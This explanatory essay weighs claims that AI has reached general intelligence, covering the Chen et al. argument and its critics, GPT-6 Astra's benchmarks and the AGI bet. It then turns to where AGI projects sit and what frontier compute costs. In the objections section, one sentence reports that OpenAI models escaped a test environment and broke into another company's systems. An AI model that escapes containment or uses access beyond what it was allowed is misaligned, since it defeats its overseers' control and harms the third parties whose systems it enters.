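Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) presented a more demanding version of the claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* that February. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each field.

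They also list what general intelligence doesn't require, according to an account by Erika Johnson of their university, UC San Diego. It doesn't have to be perfect, cover every subject, work as the human mind does or exceed human ability. The argument then has four steps:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. Today's language models provide the same kind of evidence, and often more of it than we ask of a person.
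3. It is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.
4. So today's language models have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor infers measles from a rash. Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a March 2025 study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than the actual humans. The second is expert performance, which includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because so few people achieve it. In February they thought the best models had reached the lower two tiers, and mathematical results from the following months make a fair case that models have reached the third.

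The weak point is that the argument starts with the whole range of human cognitive tasks but, because no one person can do almost all of them, switches to the much lower standard of what one person needs to count as intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, states the conclusion in terms of individuals: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The difference matters in practice. Henry Molaison, a famous neuroscience patient, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on IQ tests, and nobody would deny that he was intelligent, but he couldn't have run a doctor's reception desk. Even if Chen and his co-authors are completely right about intelligence, it doesn't follow that a machine can do any human intellectual task.

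### The objections they answer

The comment responds to ten objections. One is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that recombines patterns from its training data and must fail on anything really new. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) summarises the reply that models solve unpublished mathematical problems. The proofs of the following months have made that reply much stronger. A more careful form of the objection is that models can only fill in gaps between examples they have seen. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* points out that this is hard even to define, because text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect.

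Critics also say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen under different circumstances. GPT-6 Astra has since given this answer some support. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote itself compact notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make, in order. Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see one in an OpenAI product, but added that nobody outside the company knows how robust the ability is.

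The objection about agency is that models don't form their own goals. The comment compares them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked and would still count as intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this comparison dismissed the objection far too quickly, because setting new goals when a situation changes may be part of general intelligence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This weakens the objection more than the oracle comparison does, because it suggests that a lack of initiative isn't the main problem.

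Two of the answers are less convincing. Language models need vastly more examples than a child does, and the comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took a year. That's true of playing chess, but a lot of intellectual work consists of learning. If an employer has to explain a new booking system to a machine a thousand times, the machine is worse than a person at that part of the job, however well it does afterwards.

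The comment also excuses models' invented facts because people have false memories and state them confidently. But people often know where they are likely to be wrong. A receptionist who isn't sure whether the doctor is in on Thursday, for example, says so and checks. One reader of Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of their answers to distrust, and that you can't predict a language model's errors in this way.

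The comment answers the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment first defines general intelligence through the tasks humans can do, then dismisses some of those tasks as an "anthropocentric bias" when machines can't do them. Hawking's example shows that a person can think brilliantly without moving much, but it doesn't show that the tasks which need movement involve no thought.

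### Black boxes, look-up tables and pigeons

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation available for human behaviour, because we don't fully understand how the mind produces it. Engineers designed language models, however, and know that they work by predicting text, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what the models do. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't account for.

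No machine could meet this standard, because everything a computer does has a mechanism. A machine whose engineers fully understood it could never qualify, however well it performed. By the same test, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every thought by the firing of nerve cells. The phrase "it predicts the next word" describes what a model is trained to do, but not how it arrives at a correct proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

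Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes the point better on Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything you know. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if you knew that people had spent years making convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a person without a phone, but weaker evidence in a system that engineers built to produce them. He adds that an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible question would pass any typed test without understanding anything.

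Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so people often dismiss the example. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller, and cites language models as proof. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to show.

Maudlin and Vannacci are arguing about whether models are intelligent. A machine could do the work without being intelligent, as in Searle's Chinese room, so Maudlin's table would count as AGI for anyone who only wanted the tasks done.

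Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute the claimed performance. They say that benchmarks test separate skills in tidy conditions, and that developers increasingly train for them. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, and nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason in general. The paper's most useful evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

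Some of the paper is already dated. It plays down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but that description doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. Its complaint that models depend on people to set up tasks and correct the results has held up better, and agrees with what Epoch AI found in its own office in November.

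The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and the answer is yes in some senses and no in others. GPT-5's uneven Hendrycks scores support this view. It's a good reason to stop asking for a single yes or no about "intelligence", but anyone who commits to a written definition can still ask whether a machine meets it.

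### September 2026

The claim moved from journals to company announcements with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said people might later date AGI's arrival to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

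OpenAI's official account didn't use the term AGI and listed benchmark scores instead. Sam Altman had recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

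Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his statements about AGI are hard to reconcile. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, and that it had been achieved. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he later called the milestone senseless on an earnings call. His September post didn't mention the $1 billion test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Fortune that Astra could pass the test in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees such a company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

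Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition was stable enough for anyone to judge the claim. She described this as a philosophy-of-science problem mistaken for a benchmark problem.

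The economist Basil Halperin suggested looking at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, long-term rates after inflation should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If they expected the 5% or 10% growth that AI executives talk about, these rates might be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, and Astra hardly moved them. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because a machine could match people at intellectual work and still spread slowly through offices, hospitals and courts.

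### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

Brockman's best evidence was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games, but Astra used about half as many per level on average. The organisation called this a major milestone, though it said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

One reason ARC Prize gives is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. It also says a future AGI should be able to solve them on the standard harness, where a model has only the notes it saves. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, and no later model has solved the games on it either.

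ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even in these games, whether Astra was as efficient as people depends on the measure. It took fewer moves but cost far more money. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, whereas human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus per game finished.

### Astra against the older tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over 75 years. The society, which grew out of the research community that adopted the term "AGI" in the 2000s, published the comparison on 10 September and concluded that no test is generally accepted.

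For the oldest tests, the evidence comes from Astra's predecessors. To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation, which GPT-4.5 had already done. To pass the Lovelace test, a system must produce something that its designers can't account for from its design. The comparison cites evidence from earlier GPT models here too, but this test has become easy to pass. Its inventors had hand-built programs in mind, and the designers of a large neural network can't fully account for most of what it does.

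The coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test all need a body, so Astra's results in mathematics don't show that it can pass them. According to the comparison, researchers haven't directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

On computer-based work, Astra's results are uneven:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
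| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work by agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

A score near 50% could still match human performance, so the percentages mean little for AGI without a human score for comparison. Hardly anyone could answer 57% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because specialists in many different subjects wrote them, but a person who completed only 41% of an office's routine processes would be performing poorly.

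### Feats of different systems don't add up

Within days of the September claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had translated it into a form that a computer could check, though it was natural to credit Astra with the solution. AGI Society uses the episode to argue that abilities demonstrated by several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them.

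If one program drives a car, another predicts protein shapes and a third proves theorems, they are three narrow systems, not one general system. The *Nature* comment has the same problem because it combines results from different models. GPT-4.5 produced the result on conversation, but later models won the gold medals at the mathematical olympiad.

A company could connect its systems and call the combination a single AGI. The label would be fair if the combination could take on an unfamiliar job, choose which parts to use, notice when one had failed, and apply what it learned to the next job. Those are some of the hardest parts of general intelligence, and if an engineer has to do them, the generality comes from the engineer.

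### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet made in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed that if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, it would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage expects AI to succeed and will give $20,000 to charity if he's wrong. Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage is right. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

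On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The evidence from Astra's launch and the days after it looks like this:

| Task | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot | No direct result | Untested |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | No direct result | Untested |
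| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | No direct result | Untested |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in simple turn-based games | Partly shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Formatted a contract in a demonstration | Untested |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a different kind of task | Untested |
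| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No direct result | Untested |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No direct result | Untested |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Navier–Stokes, but by another model | Not shown for Astra |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Did so for Navier–Stokes; the bet requires 20 papers out of 20 | Partly shown |

Astra hasn't clearly passed any of the ten, but it has clearly failed few of them. Most of the rest are unresolved because nobody has run a proper trial, so Marcus's remark doesn't mean that Astra failed all ten.

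The bar is also very high. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. A machine that did all six tasks in the first two groups would still need two from the hardest group. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that independent critics keep raising the standard. The complaint is fair about the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks, but the tasks were public 20 months before Astra, so nobody raised the standard in response to it. Marcus also signed the Hendrycks definition, which requires only the abilities of one well-educated adult, so a machine could meet that definition and still lose the bet.

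### Which definitions AI has met

The verdicts below apply to the best single system and are based on public evidence up to December 2026. "Untested" means nobody has published a full evaluation of a current model against that standard.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended abilities beyond what the model was trained for | Language models have had these since at least 2023 | Met |
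| Chen and colleagues: the breadth and depth for which we credit one person with general intelligence | Fluent conversation and expert-level results in many fields | Met, if lasting memory isn't required |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | The best model matched freelancers on 41.3% of projects; most physical work is out of reach | Not met |
| Nilsson's employment test: the jobs people ordinarily do for pay | The same, and it includes cleaning and roofing | Not met |
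| Levels of AGI, "competent": the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Far above the median in mathematics, below it in much office work; no agreed list of tasks | Untested |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties compared with a sample of adults | Good tests are scarce for four of the ten | Untested |
| ARC Prize: any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | At most 79% on the standard harness, in one kind of game | Not met |
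| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; no published total for a 2026 model | Untested since GPT-5 |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Partial evidence on two or three | Untested |

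## Where general-AI projects are located and what they cost

The systems that people have called AGI come from a handful of American companies. The work that produces frontier models takes place in very few countries and costs billions of dollars. Dozens of other groups in many countries also say they are trying to build general AI, but most are small teams that spend little.

### The 2020 survey of AGI projects

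The fullest list of general-AI projects is the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. They searched the web, academic databases, AGI journals and conference papers, the company directory Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They included a project if it was trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had shown any activity between 2018 and 2020, even just an updated website.

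The 2020 survey left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one. This rule was reasonable in 2020 but is a poor one now, because deep learning produced all of today's frontier models. The survey lists Google Brain, for example, as mainly a narrow-AI project, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer three years earlier.

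Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects, with headquarters in 23 countries and some presence in 37. The United States led 32 of them, China five and the United Kingdom four. Germany and Israel led none, though each was a partner in three. Most of the projects were small:

| Size | Approximate full-time staff | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 5 | 30 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
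| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

These bands are rough, since the team also considered funding, publications and part-time helpers. The smallest projects each seem to have been one person's hobby. The four large ones were OpenAI, DeepMind and two attempts to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both run from Lausanne, Switzerland.

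The figure of 72 is a minimum because the team relied on public information and searched mainly in English. It also didn't count people who only contributed to open-source code, although 33 projects published code that anyone could download and work on.

An earlier edition, GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the increase since then came from better searching rather than new projects. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active that year.

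Nearly all the projects that the first survey missed were small. Of the 39 that the second survey added, 37 had about 15 full-time staff or fewer, and none had more than about 30. A large public project in 2020 would therefore have been hard to overlook, at least if somebody had described it in English, but a team of three with no website could easily have been missed.

### The projects by national income

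The survey sorts projects by country but not by how rich the country is. The World Bank divides economies into four groups by national income per person, and in 2020 the lowest group had $1,035 a year or less. Two of the 72 projects had no known location. The other 70 divide as follows, using the groups in force while the team collected its data:

| Income group | Economies in the group | Countries that led a project | Projects |
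|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 15 | 55 |
| Upper-middle | 56 | 5 | 11 |
| Lower-middle | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 29 | 0 | 0 |

China and Russia led eight of the 11 projects in upper-middle-income countries. Other developing countries led seven: India led two, and Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine led one each.

The count hardly depends on which year's income groups you use. The World Bank (2021) moved Iran down a group when it reclassified countries by their 2020 income, partly because of how the bank handled Iran's several exchange rates. Using the new groups would change the middle rows to ten and five and leave the bottom row at zero.

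Including partner countries changes the distribution only slightly. Fourteen countries took part in projects without leading any. Thirteen were high-income, and the other was Ethiopia, the only African country in the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a looser rule, counting countries whose researchers had only co-written papers with a project, would have added places such as Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. None of those five was low-income.

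### iCog Labs in Addis Ababa

Ethiopia took part through OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source AGI project. In 2013, Goertzel and the Ethiopian developer Getnet Aseffa founded iCog Labs in Addis Ababa, which still works on OpenCog's current version, Hyperon. Hyperon stores knowledge as a network of linked symbols that smaller programs can search and change. One of iCog's contributions is a "pattern miner" that finds common or surprising structures in the network and saves them as new knowledge. Another is based on a psychologist's theory of how motives and emotions affect decisions. A third, MOSES, is work on how a machine can discover programs that solve a problem, so that people have to write less code.

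A small team can do much of this work on ordinary computers because it doesn't have to train an enormous network first. But the approach hasn't yet produced anything that competes with large language models.

iCog also does paid work. It helped to write the software for Sophia, a humanoid robot that can hold a conversation and make 60 facial expressions, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018). Its current products include a research assistant and a platform for studying ageing. The company now has an office in Dubai and claims more than 200 experts. That many full-time staff would make it "large" in the survey's terms, but the survey counts only the part of an organisation that works on AGI, and many of iCog's people presumably work on the products.

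The one clear example of a general-AI project from a low-income country is in Ethiopia, which was a low-income country at the time of the survey. The World Bank has since suspended Ethiopia's classification, according to a note to Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26*.

Some projects on the list need even less money than iCog. One is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. No computer can run it, so the work is mostly mathematics. Five researchers paid $100,000 a year each would cost $500,000 a year, and considerably less at Ethiopian salaries.

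### China's public programme

Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects based entirely in government institutions, both of them brain-inspired projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They concluded that no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively. China had announced a major plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI, but they thought that this and similar national plans were mainly about narrow AI.

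Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, read the same plan differently. They note that it names general AI as a key to leading the field, and they searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 for signs of such work. They selected 850 papers on what they call precursors of AGI, such as memory, common-sense reasoning and learning from a few examples. The papers had more than 2,000 authors. Five institutions in Beijing accounted for about 70% of them.

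One of the five was the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 to work on AGI. In October 2022 it became host to China's only national key laboratory for general AI. It isn't among the survey's 72 projects, perhaps because it was new or because the team searched mainly in English. A research programme spread over hundreds of universities and institutes is also easy to miss if you are looking for named projects with their own leaders.

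The 850 papers are weaker evidence than they appear. CSET's list of precursors is broad enough to include a lot of ordinary work on computer vision and robot navigation, and only 61 of the papers discuss AGI itself. The same search in the United States would probably also find a large number of papers that were not part of any government AGI programme. The institute and the key laboratory are better evidence, since the state chose to support organisations whose declared purpose is general AI. They show that state-supported AGI research exists, but not that it is close to the frontier. China's best-known models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

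### Where frontier models come from

GCRI counted projects regardless of what they had achieved. The best evidence for the years since is about finished models and the computers used to train them, and it covers far fewer countries.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or being historically important. American institutions produced 50 in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Universities ran 15 of the 72 projects in 2020 but produced only one notable model on their own in 2025.

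Computing power is even more concentrated than models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the models in Epoch's selection, according to a chart by Poleg, a writer on technology and the economy, with data up to August 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States has about 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the world's best scientific supercomputers, now have only marginal shares.

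OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI lead in compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). All five are American-owned, though DeepMind still has its headquarters in London. Anthropic and the company that became SpaceXAI didn't exist when GCRI did its survey.

### What a training run costs

The simplest estimate of the cost of a training run multiplies three numbers:

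cost = number of chips × hours of use × cost per chip per hour

A company that used 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour would spend $480 million. The hourly price covers electricity and part of the price of the chips, which the company can reuse for the next model. Buying the chips, at perhaps $30,000 each, would cost $3 billion, not including the building.

By this kind of accounting, frontier training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds from Epoch's estimates that the record cost of a single run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. A decade ago the record was less than a million dollars. The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how many chips they used or for how long.

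The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million paid for the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, generating training data and basic research. The estimate covers only one company in one year. A competitor that already knows what works could skip many of the experiments and spend far less, though it will always be behind if it only copies.

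Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. These totals cover running a business as well as developing models, since the companies also need chips to answer their customers' questions.

### The data centres

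Frontier models need data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spreading the upfront cost over the useful lives of the buildings and equipment brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. These figures come from a model of a generic American site full of recent Nvidia chips, and costs at real sites vary.

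The five largest that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States:

| Data centre | Location | Power for computers | Computing power, in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
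| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The power figures are estimates, based largely on satellite images, permits and company statements, and leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20% to 50%. They also change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

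The real costs are in line with the model. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the capital cost at $39.3 billion for New Carlisle in October and $31.2 billion for Abilene in November. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has cost about $6.4 billion so far and has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, about one-eighteenth that of Colossus 2.

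Most of the 99 sites that Epoch covers are in the United States, but it also tracks some in China and Malaysia. Its count is incomplete, partly because small data centres are the hardest to find. A gigawatt site is too large to hide easily.

Even some rich countries would struggle to host AI on the American scale. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would need power equal to about 25% of Japan's generation, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

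### Beside the budgets of Rwanda and Uganda

The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that the low-income group has shrunk to 11% of the world's economies, or about 24. Rwanda and Uganda are still in it. Rwanda's economy produced about $14 billion in 2024 and Uganda's about $54 billion. African governments have agreed on a target of spending 1% of national income on research, which neither country has reached. At 1%, Rwanda would have about $140 million a year for research of every kind, including medicine and agriculture, and Uganda about $540 million.

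One frontier training run would use up all of Rwanda's research money, probably for several years, and most or all of Uganda's for one year. A one-gigawatt data centre costs more than twice Rwanda's annual GDP. OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 is nearly as large as Uganda's economy.

Rwanda also has far too little electricity. All its power stations can generate roughly 0.4 GW, a third of what the computers at Colossus 2 can draw. Uganda has about 2 GW, and a copy of Colossus 2 would take more than half of that, not counting cooling. According to *An Open Door*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, close to the 430 to 500 that all households in sub-Saharan Africa are expected to use in 2030.

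Ethiopia is an exception on electricity. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, which opened in 2025, can generate up to about 5 GW, roughly four times what the computers at Colossus 2 can draw, though the dam's average output is much lower. Ethiopia would still need tens of billions of dollars for chips and buildings.

Rwanda could, however, afford to train a smaller model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts a system as "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A model near the bottom of that range would cost well under 1% of the $140 million. That is about a thousandth of the cost of a frontier run, and the model would be correspondingly less capable.

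## What the absence of projects in low-income countries shows

No low-income country led any of the 70 general-AI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues could place on a map in 2020. By itself, this is weak evidence of what those countries decided about AGI. They may have considered it and concluded that it isn't realistic, or that clean water matters more, but they would also have no projects if they had never considered it.

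### Five explanations for the same zero

At least five explanations fit the count. Each also predicts something besides the zero, so it is possible to test them:

| Explanation | What else you would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Low-income countries prefer to fund other things | Plans or budgets that compare possible uses of money and put general AI low |
| They lack the means | Little advanced AI research of any kind, and more of it where incomes are higher |
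| They doubt that AGI is feasible | Officials or researchers who say so, and more doubt than in countries that have projects |
| They plan to use systems from elsewhere | Spending on buying and adapting foreign AI |
| The survey missed their projects | New finds from searches in French, Arabic or Portuguese |

Several of these can be true together. For example, a ministry may choose vaccines over a research laboratory partly because it can't afford both.

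Doubt about feasibility is probably the least important reason for the absence of projects in low-income countries. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, and many of them work in North America, where many of the projects are, so such doubt can't explain much of the difference between countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises most developing countries against building frontier models in the near future, but its reason is the cost, not that general AI is impossible.

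Undercounting is a better explanation for the absence of small projects than of large ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, which most low-income countries don't use as an official language, and one of these countries, North Korea, would be unlikely to publicize an AGI project. But the survey would have had to miss a lot to find no projects at all. If low-income countries had seven small projects and the search had a 50% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all seven would be under 1%. Even with an 80% chance of missing each, the search would find at least one about four times in five.

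### How surprising is a zero?

Whether the zero needs explaining depends on how many projects you would have expected. Suppose that projects start around the world in proportion to some measure of size, such as income. If low-income countries have a share *s* of the world total and there are *n* projects, then:

expected number = *n* × *s*

chance of none = (1 − *s*)^*n*

The 25 low-income countries had a combined GDP of $643 billion in 2025 and 767 million people, 23% of them online, according to the World Bank's *Low income* data page. The World Bank puts the whole world's GDP at $118 trillion and its population at 8.2 billion, with 74% online. For 70 projects, these figures give:

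| If projects followed | Low-income share | Expected projects | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.54% | 0.4 | 68% |
| Internet users | 2.9% | 2.0 | 13% |
| Population | 9.3% | 6.5 | 0.1% |

The figures are from five years after the survey, but using older ones changes little. With the 2021 low-income share of world population, 8.7%, the chance that no project falls in the bottom row rises only to 0.2%.

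Finding no projects in low-income countries would be very unlikely if projects were distributed by population, but quite likely if they were distributed by wealth. There was never much reason to expect them to be distributed by population, since about half the people in low-income countries have no electricity.

The same numbers show how far the zero should change anyone's mind. Suppose you start with two explanations and think them equally likely. Either low-income countries deliberately stayed out, which guarantees a zero, or projects simply follow income, which produces a zero 68% of the time. Once you learn that there were none, the probability of a deliberate choice is:

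1 / (1 + 0.68) = about 59%

It was 50% before, so the survey has told you very little.

The formula also assumes that projects are independent, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many shared staff, parent organisations or partners. The United States led 32 of the 70 projects, although it has only about a quarter of the world's GDP. This clustering makes a count of zero elsewhere more likely than the table indicates.

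The absence of large projects in low-income countries means even less. If the survey's four large projects had been distributed among countries in proportion to population, there would still have been a 68% chance that none was in a low-income country.

### Germany had none either

Leading no project doesn't show that a country has rejected AGI. If it did, Germany, which led none of the 70 projects, would be a much better example than Rwanda. Germany's GDP was $4.46 trillion in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Germany* data page, or about 4% of the world's. If projects were distributed in proportion to GDP, Germany would be expected to lead about three and would have only about a 6% chance of leading none. Italy, South Korea and Spain also led none, while Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, led one.

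Germany had money, universities and reliable electricity, so lack of means can't explain why it led no projects. A preference for other research might explain it, but so might chance or the way the survey assigned projects to countries, since Germany was a partner in three. The 6% is also less striking than it looks, because Germany was chosen as the example for having led none, and anyone who checks a couple of dozen large economies has a good chance of finding one like it.

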